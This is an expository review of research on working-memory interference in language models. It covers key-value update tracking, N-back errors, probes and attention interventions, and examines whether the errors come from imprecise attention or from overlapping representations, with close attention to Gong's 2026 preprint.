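In the 2-back series b, f, k, f, r, k, the last k should be compared with the f two places earlier. Suppose one head retrieves that f with a strength of 1, while other heads retrieve the earlier k, which is a lure, with a strength of 0.6. If a later layer outputs "match" whenever the current letter appears in the retrieved content with a strength above 0.5, the model makes a false alarm even though one head retrieved the correct letter.

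### Asking for the latest value

Psychologists call it proactive interference when earlier material disrupts the recall of later material. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested language models for it with lists in which the same keys receive new values again and again. Their sample prompt asks the model to act as a secretary and track three keys:

| Key | First value | Second value | Third value | Last value |
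|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual art | Braque | Pollock | Basquiat | seascape |
| Tools | hook remover | plunger | ruler | hammer |
| Landform | moraine | plain | valley | dune |

The prompt lists key-value pairs in a single stream that switches between keys, beginning with "visual art: Braque; tools: hook remover". The model must then give the current value of each key. In this example, the right answers are seascape, hammer and dune. The experiments used 46 keys with 3 to 400 values each and tested models from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok available in May 2025.

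Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates per key, n:

accuracy ≈ a − b log n

Each doubling of n lowers accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. The larger models started with perfect scores. At 400 updates, the largest still did relatively well, while all but one of the next tier had fallen to zero. The shape of the decline depended on the order of the updates. When Wang and Sun presented them in strict sequence instead of shuffling them, accuracy stayed near perfect up to a threshold and then collapsed.

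The answers are close to the question, though not always right before it. If the updates to the 46 keys are in random order, then on average a key's last value is about 46 updates from the end, and the earliest of the 46 last values is about 200 from the end. With 400 updates per key, the stream has 18,400 updates, so nearly all the answers are in roughly the last 1%.

More updates also make the text longer. To separate the two effects, Wang and Sun kept the stream at a fixed length and varied how many of the 46 keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two keys but less than 5% right with all 46, so length cannot be the only cause. The result also complicates the interference account, because each key had at least 124 outdated values in both conditions. The difficulty seems to depend partly on how many answers the model must retrieve at once.

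Longer values reduced accuracy even more steeply. With 20 updates per key, no model exceeded 40% accuracy when each value was a string of ten words. Wang and Sun conclude that updates, keys and value length all draw on one limited resource. However, the prompt asked for the exact string. A model that got each word right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would reproduce a ten-word value only 35% of the time, even with no increase in interference.

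### Telling the model to forget

People can deliberately set aside outdated information, and Wang and Sun cite research in which people's recall of the latest value levels off as old values accumulate. To test whether models could also set aside old values, they inserted an instruction near the end of the stream to forget all earlier updates to a key. At 100 updates per key, the instruction raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and the wrong answers now clustered on values just before it. The instruction repeats the key's name, which may have drawn attention to that part of the text, but no one recorded the attention weights.

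Asking models to first describe where the answers were did not help either. Their descriptions correctly placed the answers at the end, but the models still failed to retrieve them. Reasoning models did no better than their ordinary counterparts in three of four comparisons.

Wang and Sun got much better results when they inserted a fake exchange before the remaining updates, consisting of a question about the current values, a made-up reply, and a new request. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well at 150 updates per key as it had at 30 to 45 without the exchange. The old values were still in the input, so their presence alone does not determine accuracy. The model can evidently give them less influence when the input is formatted as if an earlier task has ended.

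### First values and last values

The opposite effect, retroactive interference, occurs when later material disrupts recall of earlier material. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last*, measured both effects in 39 models. They gave each model 46 keys with an initial value, followed by 3 to 300 shuffled updates per key, and asked for either the first or the last value. At 300 updates, average accuracy was 27% for first values and 2% for last values.

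Their endurance score is the area under the accuracy curve, with the number of updates on a logarithmic scale. A perfect model would score about 188. All 39 models had a higher score for first values, but the gap varied enormously:

| Model | First value | Last value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128.3 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 134.6 | 87.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 141.7 | 57.2 |
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
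| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 178.4 | 170.3 |

Across all models, the two scores were almost unrelated (correlation 0.21). Model size explained 49% of the variation in the first-value score but only 6% in the last-value score. Chattaraj and Raj take this as evidence for two separate mechanisms, but acknowledge that behaviour alone cannot rule out a single mechanism. The finding about size is uncertain because they had to estimate the parameter counts of closed models. Wang and Sun, who left closed models out of their analysis of size, found that larger models did resist old values better.

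When models were asked for the last value, 56% of their errors gave another value of the same key, compared with 46% when they were asked for the first. In most of the remaining errors they returned no value, and fewer than 1% of errors were values that had never appeared. Wang and Sun, in contrast, found that invented values became increasingly common at high loads.

In the models, old associations disrupt new ones more than the reverse, whereas comparable experiments on people usually find the opposite. Chattaraj and Raj did not test people, and they note that the human result depends on conditions such as how thoroughly people learned the first list. They suggest that early values gain influence in the same way as attention sinks, but they did not measure attention.

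The design may also favour the first values because they appear together in one block at the start, where each key occurs exactly once, while the last values are scattered among other updates. A fairer comparison would end with a similar block of last values. Another possible reason for the first values' advantage is that the residual stream at a last value may contain information from all the earlier values, while the residual stream at a first value contains nothing from later updates.

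Some studies find less severe interference. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models for the fan effect, in which a fact about something becomes harder to recall as more facts about it are learned. The models showed the effect but were more accurate than people and less affected. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, 2026) also suggests that modern systems can substantially reduce interference. In Wang and colleagues' ten memory tests, models were nearly perfect by default, and instructions to imitate human memory generally made little difference. Results became much more human-like when the researchers forced the models to work through a small external memory. Interference may therefore appear only at loads well beyond those of ordinary memory tests, at least in newer models.

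### Recency in the N-back task

In the N-back task, models are usually biased towards recent items. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, gave Qwen2.5 models a version with an X on a grid, presented as text or as an image. On each trial they recorded how much more probable "match" was than "no match". This preference fitted the correct answers for 1-back better than those for 2-back or 3-back, whichever task the instructions specified.

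This resembles the behaviour of Hu and Lewis's weak models, which did 1-back throughout, so it may reflect models doing the wrong task rather than interference. The 1-back trials are more informative because the models followed the instructed rule on them. On grids of 4 × 4 or larger, they had more trouble recognising a non-match if the X had recently been on the same square. Such lures are rarer on larger grids. Performance generally improved with grid size, even though the text-only model named the X's position correctly on 80.5% of 3 × 3 grids and only 55% of 7 × 7 grids. This supports the earlier suggestion that ChatGPT did better on a larger grid because the items interfered less.

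A recency bias among the last few items is compatible with an advantage for the first values in a stream of thousands. In Wang and Sun's experiment, the wrong answers with few updates were mostly values just before the last one. As updates accumulated, the errors spread to much older values, including the first.

### Overlapping representations

Xiong and colleagues examined the models' internals to find the source of such errors. A two-layer transformer can solve their task, so the architecture itself does not impose the limit. The pretrained models they tested got worse as the load increased, and their errors were biased by recency and stimulus statistics.

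Models with better working memory tended to score higher on standard benchmarks, much as working memory is correlated with general intelligence in people. The correlation in models is weak evidence about the mechanism, since a better-trained model may do better at both.

The more important finding is that the models hold several items at once in entangled representations. A later layer that reads one item from such a representation also picks up part of the others, so successful recall depends on suppressing the irrelevant content. Xiong and colleagues report that models with very different levels of performance all worked this way.

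To test whether the overlap caused errors, Xiong and colleagues suppressed information about the content of the stimuli inside the models, and performance improved. In the N-back task, they weakened the directions in the residual stream that encode each letter's identity. This probably helped because they intervened at the position where the model answers. If the model has already compared the letters by then, any remaining information about their identity can only bias the decision.

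Gong repeated the intervention on his own set of models and found that the improvement was largest in the weakest models. The intervention raised d′ by a median of only 0.11 across 28 combinations of model and N. An increase is consistent with the interference account, but one this small leaves most of the decline unexplained. Suppressing a single direction may remove only a small part of the interfering content, so the result does not show the total amount of interference.

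### Why these errors fit both accounts

The precision account also predicts errors on neighbouring items. In the series b, f, k, f, r, k, the same false alarm could arise in two ways:

| | Precision account | Interference account |
|---|---|---|
| Where attention goes at the last k | largely to the lure, k | mostly to the source token, f |
| What reaches the decision | mainly k | f, mixed with k from elsewhere |
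| Answer | match | match |

An experimenter cannot tell from the answer alone which of these happened. Asking the model to name the letter it retrieved would not settle this either, because a corrupted readout could also produce the wrong name.

The log-linear decline is equally ambiguous. All the updates to a key have the same name, so a head that matches on that name can distinguish the last update only by its position. Suppose the last update's score is 4 higher than each of the others. By the formula for softmax dispersion, its attention weight is 0.96 with 2 competitors, 0.53 with 49 and 0.12 with 399. In the middle of its range, this weight falls almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of competitors. If accuracy followed the weight, imprecise attention would produce a decline much like the one that Wang and Sun attribute to interference. The model may be unable to find the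 last of 400 identical keys, although Wang and Sun describe the search as easy because the target is always the last value.

Even overlapping representations are consistent with either account. A head that gives 0.6 of its attention to the source token and 0.4 to a neighbour adds a mixture of both to the residual stream, so suppressing the neighbour's content might improve the answer. Gong points out that attention averaged over trials peaks at the source token but leaves some weight on its neighbours, and that an average cannot show where attention went on trials the model got wrong. In his October 2026 experiments, he examined those trials separately.

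## What attention does when the model makes an error, October 2026

Gong tested the precision and interference accounts on the errors of 15 pretrained language models. Seven are Pythia models, four are GPT-2 and four are Qwen2.5, with sizes from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. He concluded in favour of the interference account. The paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026, and its results have not yet been peer reviewed or replicated.

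### The pattern of errors

Each prompt begins with a one-sentence instruction, the value of N and three demonstration series with correct answers. The test series follows, with one letter per line and a mark after each letter for "match" or "no match". Earlier lines always show the correct mark.

The median d′ across the 15 models was 2.57 at N = 1, 1.93 at N = 2, 1.40 at N = 3 and 0.52 at N = 6. Most false alarms came from lures. At N = 2, the median false-alarm rate was 0.79 on lures one step from the right distance, but 0.04 on other non-matches. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the rate on lures (0.96) was higher than the hit rate (0.93). The models' answers evidently depend on whether a letter has occurred recently, but little on its exact distance.

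### Choosing heads by their effect

Hu and Lewis's MRAT measures how strongly a head attends to the source token, whether or not the head affects the answer. Gong selected heads by their effect instead. He ranked them by activation patching from one series (clean) into another with a different letter N steps back (corrupted):

recovered share = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted)

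Here g is the model's score for "match" minus its score for "no match", averaged over trials. If g is 2 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, and copying one head's output raises g from −1 to 0.2, that head recovers 0.4 of the gap.

This is a better basis for studying errors than choosing the heads with the highest attention weights, because it excludes heads that attend strongly but contribute nothing. However, Gong copied each head's output at every position in the series but recorded attention only from the current letter. A head could therefore rank high because of what it does on an earlier line, and its attention from the current letter would then be poor evidence of its role.

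### Where attention went on missed matches

Gong calls the line N steps back the target. For each of the five highest-ranked heads, he added up the attention weights from the current letter to all the tokens in a line, then averaged the totals over the heads. Attention counts as having located the target if the target line has a higher average than either adjacent line.

When the model missed a match, its attention was usually on the target. The median share of misses with attention elsewhere was 16% at N = 2, 7% at N = 3 and 8% at N = 4. If misdirected attention caused most misses, these shares should be much higher.

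Gong then examined what the heads passed on when they did attend to the target. He trained a simple classifier to predict the right answer from the five heads' outputs, using up to 4,000 trials that the model answered correctly, and then applied it to the misses. The table gives the median shares.

| What happened on the missed match | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention was not on the target | 16% | 7% |
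| Attention was on the target, and the heads' output indicated a match | 43% | 38% |
| Attention was on the target, but the heads' output indicated no match | 41% | 55% |

In the second row, later layers lost or overrode the heads' output. In the third, that output was already wrong, although an attention map would have looked like successful retrieval.

The medians exclude GPT-2 Large, where attention was off target on 72% of misses at N = 2 and 54% at N = 3. Including it would not change the first row after rounding, but the model is a clear exception to the general result.

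The third row is also hard to interpret because the rule for counting a target as located is lenient. Suppose the target line gets 0.06 of the attention and its neighbours get 0.05 and 0.04. The target counts as located, although 94% of the attention went elsewhere. The heads' output might then indicate "no match" because so little of it came from the target. That would be a failure of precision, but Gong's count puts it in the other category.

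*Magnifying What Matters* (2026) reports a similar result for models that read text from images. When these models answered incorrectly, their attention still favoured the parts of the image that contained the evidence, almost as much as when they answered correctly. Here too, the comparison is with attention to other parts of the input, so it does not show that the models attended to the evidence strongly enough.

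### Attention on lures

False alarms on lures show the opposite pattern, with a neighbouring line getting more attention than the target in 91% to 96% of cases. At first sight, this is what the precision account predicts.

Both results could have the same simple cause. Attention heads search largely by content, so the current letter draws attention to earlier copies of itself. On a match, the copy is on the target line. On a lure trial, it is on a neighbouring line. The series b, f, k, f, r, k from the earlier 2-back example illustrates this with an invented head that gives 0.30 to a line with the current letter and 0.02 to any other:

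| Current letter | One step back | Two steps back (target) | Three steps back | Result under Gong's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f at position 4, a match | k: 0.02 | f: 0.30 | b: 0.02 | target located |
| k at position 6, a lure | r: 0.02 | f: 0.02 | k: 0.30 | neighbour preferred |

This head is insensitive to distance, yet it would attend most to the target on every miss with no lure beside the target, and more to the neighbour than to the target on every false alarm to a lure. This is close to what Gong found. High attention to the target on a match is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the letter *N steps back* rather than a recent copy of the current letter. Non-matches without a lure are more informative, because only distance distinguishes the target from the other letters.

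Lures also affect overall performance more than misses do. If a third of the letters are matches, as in Hu and Lewis's series, the typical hit rate of 0.81 and false-alarm rate of 0.23 would produce about 1.5 misses and 3.7 false alarms in 24 letters. So the result that most favours the interference account concerns misses, the less common kind of error.

Gong argues that the model's activations still record the matching letter's position even when the model mistakes a lure for a match. He thinks the model has the information it needs but fails to use it.

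### What a probe can read

To support this, Gong trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to a model's activations to find out what information they contain. The probes had to distinguish matches from lures, so the current letter had occurred recently in both cases and only its distance differed. Gong tested each probe on series excluded from its training data.

He compared the probes with the model's own preference for "match" over "no match", using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen match scores higher than a randomly chosen lure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

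| | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the model's own preference | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| AUC of the probe | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| False alarms on lures that the probe correctly classified as lures | 95% | 86% |

The difference is large, especially for the false alarms. The evidence from the GPT-2 family is weaker at N = 3, where the probe had an AUC of 0.84 to 0.89 and detected 53% to 69% of the lures that had misled the model. Gong acknowledges that these models lose some of the information by the last layer.

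Probes give similar results on other recall tasks. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, assigned values to keys, added filler text and asked for one of the values. On trials where Qwen2.5-3B named the wrong value after 256 filler tokens, a probe recovered the right one 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. At a distance of 1,024 tokens, repeating the correct assignment closer to the question raised the number of right answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. That improvement doesn't distinguish the two accounts, because a nearby copy is also easier for attention to find.

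Probes may detect information that a model never uses, which is their main weakness. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models can encode linguistic properties even when their task does not require them. Gong accepts this and claims only that the distance of the match is linearly decodable. He relies on interventions to find out what affects the decision.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) raises a related objection. Suppose the correct answer Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model's last internal state equals Z exactly. The model gives option 0 a score of 0 and option 1 a score of Z − 2, so it always chooses option 0. A probe reading the internal state would be right on every error, but this doesn't show that the last step discarded the information. The scores still contain the answer, since the score for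 option 1 is −2 when Z = 0 and −1 when Z = 1. The errors come from a constant bias against option 1.

Gong's comparison largely avoids this problem because AUC ignores constant biases. In the example, the difference between the two scores would have an AUC of 1, the same as the probe's. An AUC of 0.63 therefore shows that the models' preference separates matches from lures poorly.

It does not show at what stage the separation failed. The lure false alarms are a further problem, because if the selected heads attend to the lure, the vectors they pass on may contain the lure's position as well as its letter. A probe could use that position to recognise the lure. We would therefore expect near-perfect decoding of the lure's distance if attention had gone to the wrong line, so such decoding is not evidence that the model also retrieved the right one.

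### Sharpening attention and suppressing letters

If imprecise attention causes the errors, sharpening it should reduce them. Gong tested this by lowering the softmax temperature in the three highest-ranked heads. In a separate test, he mean-ablated the ten highest-ranked heads.

To test the interference account, he weakened the information about letters on every line except the target. A set of 19 directions in the residual stream distinguishes the 20 letters that the task uses. At the input to the first layer and after every layer, he changed the vector h at each token of a non-target line to

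h′ = h − α P(h − μ)

where μ is the average vector, P keeps only the part of its input that lies in the letter directions, and α is the share removed. With α = 0.5, half the information about the letter's identity goes. The table gives the median change in d′ for each intervention. The last two rows cover N = 2 and 3, and the others N = 2 to 4.

| Intervention | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen attention in three heads | +0.05 |
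| Ablate ten heads | −0.93 |
| Halve letter information on non-target lines | +0.60 |
| Weaken the same number of random directions there | −0.03 |
| Flatten attention in three heads (temperature 2) | −0.32 |
| Remove letter information on the target line | −1.54 |

Suppression improved performance in 42 of the 43 usable combinations of model and N. Nearly all of the benefit came from fewer false alarms, whose median rate fell from 0.23 to 0.09, while the hit rate barely changed (0.81 to 0.83). The gain is also much larger than the 0.11 Gong obtained using Xiong and colleagues' intervention, which suppresses letter information without exempting the target.

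The temperature results are good evidence that attention weights matter for recall in these models, because flattening attention lowers d′ even though it leaves the value vectors in place. They are also good evidence that too little sharpness is not the main problem. Gong tried seven temperatures on all the heads at once, and d′ was highest with slightly flatter attention in 20 of 30 combinations, with the original temperature in 8, and with sharper attention in only 2.

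### Why sharpening can achieve so little

Gong offers a mathematical reason for the weak effect of sharpening. Suppose a head gives the target a weight of 1 − ε. All other lines together get ε, so whatever they contribute through this head is limited:

|contribution of other lines| ≤ ε c_max

where c_max is the most that any one of them could contribute if it had all the attention. With ε = 0.1 and c_max = 2, the other lines can shift the decision by at most 0.2 through this head. Sharpening cannot remove more interference than that. The rest reaches the decision by other routes, such as other heads, and sharpening this head leaves those untouched.

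He also describes the decision with a simple linear model:

d′ = (S + (1 − α)β) / √((1 − α)²σ_D² + σ_z²)

S is the separation between matches and non-matches produced by the correct comparison. The other letters shift this separation by β, which Gong assumes is zero or negative, and add noise with variance σ_D². Noise from other sources has variance σ_z², and α is again the share of letter information removed. If S = 1.8, β = −0.2, σ_D² = 0.36 and σ_z² = 0.64, then d′ is 1.60 without suppression. With α = 0.5, suppression reduces both the bias and the noise, so the numerator rises to 1.70, the denominator falls to about 0.85, and d′ becomes 1.99.

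The bound is correct but useful only when ε is small. A head can satisfy Gong's rule for locating the target with a weight of 0.06 on it, but ε is then 0.94 and the bound rules out almost nothing. In most false alarms to lures, the neighbour gets more attention than the target, so ε is more than a half.

Sharpening is unlikely to correct those errors, because it favours whichever line already has the most weight. In the invented example above, the lure has 15 times the target's weight, and a temperature of 0.5 would raise that to 225 times. The failure of sharpening is therefore evidence against the view that attention is too spread out, but it does not show whether attention on the wrong line causes the false alarms.

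The linear model also assumes that S stays the same when the other letters are suppressed. This is doubtful in a real transformer because those letters also affect the search. Gong weakens them from the first layer onwards, so a lure's key matches the current letter's query less well. Suppression may improve the answer partly by moving attention from the lure to the target, which would repair the search as well as the readout. Gong acknowledges that he did not derive the linear model from the trained models' weights.

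The comparison between the two interventions is also uneven, because the experimenter has to know which line is the target to suppress all the others, but not to sharpen. Suppression therefore effectively marks the target for the model. A model that only detects whether the current letter occurred recently would do better after suppression, because the only copy left at full strength would be the one at the right distance.

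Ravulapalli and Chadha asked Pythia-1.4B which of several values belonged to a name, then pushed its activations towards a chosen value. At an early stage of training, pushing towards the value that a probe decoded corrected 56 of 298 errors, while pushing towards the true value, which the experimenters supplied, corrected 239. An intervention that uses the right answer can evidently correct many errors without revealing what caused them.

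### Redirecting attention to the right value

A fairer test would also give the attention heads the target's location. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on a different task. A user states a preference, such as gluten-free meals, and later changes it, perhaps to Mediterranean food. The model must give the current preference while the old ones remain in the text. Wang and Sun's experiments had the same basic design, but Guo and colleagues also examined the models' internals.

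The wrong answers were almost always old values. In one version of the task, 331 of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 wrong answers were earlier values of the right variable. As in Gong's study, probes could still read the correct answer, which was the variable's current value. On these errors, they gave it an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama 3.1 8B. With shuffled labels, the average was between 3.2% and 6.4%.

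Guo and colleagues measured how the attention at the answer position was divided between old and current values:

old-value share = A_old / (A_old + A_current)

In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of a head's attention that went to old values rather than the current one was 19.4 percentage points higher on errors than on correct answers, after adjusting for prompt length. Llama showed no clear difference. The Qwen result is the correlation that the claim about errors requires. A probe could read the right value on the same kind of trial, so a successful probe doesn't rule out misdirected attention.

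In selected heads, they then added a bias β to the attention scores of the current value's tokens and subtracted it from those of the old values' tokens. This multiplies the ratio of the current value's weight to the old values' weight by e^(2β). If the current value has a weight of 0.10 and the old values together have 0.40, β = 1 changes these to about 0.30 and 0.16. A program that parsed the text supplied the positions of the values, so the intervention, like Gong's suppression, used outside information about which item was correct.

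| Model | Bias | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Old-value errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | adapted to each input | 16% | 95% | 678 of 711 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | adapted to each input | 28% | 93% | 514 of 541 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | adapted to each input | 42% | 89% | 395 of 467 |
| Mistral 7B | adapted to each input | 5% | 81% | 564 of 674 |
| Gemma 2 9B | adapted to each input | 47% | 92% | 407 of 455 |
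| Qwen2.5-7B | fixed | 38% | 69% | 208 of 487 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | fixed | 41% | 42% | 13 of 491 |

In the five models with an adapted bias, redirecting attention corrected between 84% and 95% of the errors. Changing random heads or positions had less effect, and reversing the bias lowered accuracy. At least 98% of previously correct answers stayed correct. This is strong evidence that attention can determine which value a model returns, and explaining errors requires this kind of intervention on failed trials.

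As with DySCO, though, the extra attention might only compensate for a fault in a later layer. Other evidence from Guo and colleagues points more directly to a fault in the search. In Pythia-160M, one of the models that Gong tested, they identified and removed heads that promote old values. This corrected 38.4% of the old-value answers on new examples, compared with 8.7% when they removed random heads from the same layers. In further tests, they traced the fault mainly to how the heads match queries with keys, while the value vectors transmitted whatever the head attended to.

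The two studies may be consistent with each other. When a model has to return a value, a head that attends to the right token and copies it has almost finished the task. In the N-back task, the model must still compare the retrieved letter with the current one and answer with a mark, so it has more chances to make an error after the search. However, Guo and colleagues' results rule out the general inference that attention is not at fault whenever sharpening fails.

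### Differences between small and large models

Gong reports that larger models spread the task over more heads and gain more from suppression. The ablation results seem to support the first claim, since removing ten heads lowered d′ by about 1.6 in the two smallest Pythia models but by only 0.21 in Qwen2.5-14B.

However, ten heads are a very different share of each model. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the family, lists 48 heads for the smallest version, in 6 layers of 8. The table gives the median change in d′ over the usable values of N from 2 to 4.

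| Model | Attention heads | Ten heads as a share of all heads | Ten heads ablated | Letter information on other lines halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 48 | 21% | −1.60 | +0.22 |
| Pythia-160m | 144 | 7% | −1.62 | +0.30 |
| Pythia-410m | 384 | 3% | −1.18 | +0.61 |
| Pythia-1b | 128 | 8% | −1.70 | +0.39 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 384 | 3% | −0.93 | +0.46 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 1,024 | 1% | −1.01 | +0.34 |
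| Pythia-6.9b | 1,024 | 1% | −0.55 | +1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1,920 | 0.5% | −0.21 | +0.76 |

Pythia-1b has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia-410m but only a third as many heads, and ablation hurts it more. The number of heads therefore seems to explain part of the trend. It does not explain all of it, because Pythia-2.8b and Pythia-6.9b have the same number of heads, yet ablation hurts the larger one about half as much.

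In Pythia-70m, removing ten random heads from the same layers caused most of the damage that removing the selected heads did. It lowered d′ by 1.08 at N = 2 and 1.28 at N = 3, compared with 1.71 and 1.49 for the selected heads. In the other models, removing random heads usually made little difference.

A small loss after ablation may also mean that other components compensated. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when experimenters disabled one attention layer, another layer's effect increased. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models of various sizes and families partly compensated for the loss of single heads. If this compensation is stronger in the largest models, the ten selected heads could matter more in normal operation than Gong's figures suggest.

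Researchers still disagree about what this compensation is. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), some components already oppose each other in the intact model, so removing one changes that balance and does not necessarily trigger a repair. On either view, the drop in d′ does not reliably measure how much a head normally contributes.

Suppression tends to help larger models more, but the trend is uneven. In the Pythia family, the largest model benefits most, although Pythia-2.8b benefits less than Pythia-410m, which is about a seventh of its size.

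### The exception of Qwen2.5-14B

In Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model in the study, attention was off target on 68% of misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3, compared with 14% and 45% in Qwen2.5-7B. Gong states in the abstract that the heads attend to the target on most missed matches in all three families. This holds for the typical model in each family, but not for Qwen2.5-14B, which had the highest d′ at N = 1 and N = 2.

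These figures could mean that misdirected attention causes most of the misses in Qwen2.5-14B. But the five heads that Gong recorded are about 0.25% of the model's heads, and ablating the ten highest-ranked heads lowered d′ by only 0.48 at N = 2 and 0.17 at N = 3. The model may rely mostly on other components, in which case these heads reveal little about whether misdirected attention causes its errors. Consistent with this, Guo and colleagues corrected almost nothing when they applied a fixed bias to selected heads in a model of the same size, although the model answered correctly 98.5% of the time when a reminder restated the current value. Their bias may have been too weak, however.

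Gong's other evidence does extend to this model. The probe distinguished matches from lures perfectly at both values of N, and suppression raised d′ by 0.46 at N = 2 and 1.78 at N = 3. He warns that the account based on individual heads may not apply to models with more than 14 billion parameters, because the heads he identified matter less as models grow, but by his own figures it already fails at 14 billion.
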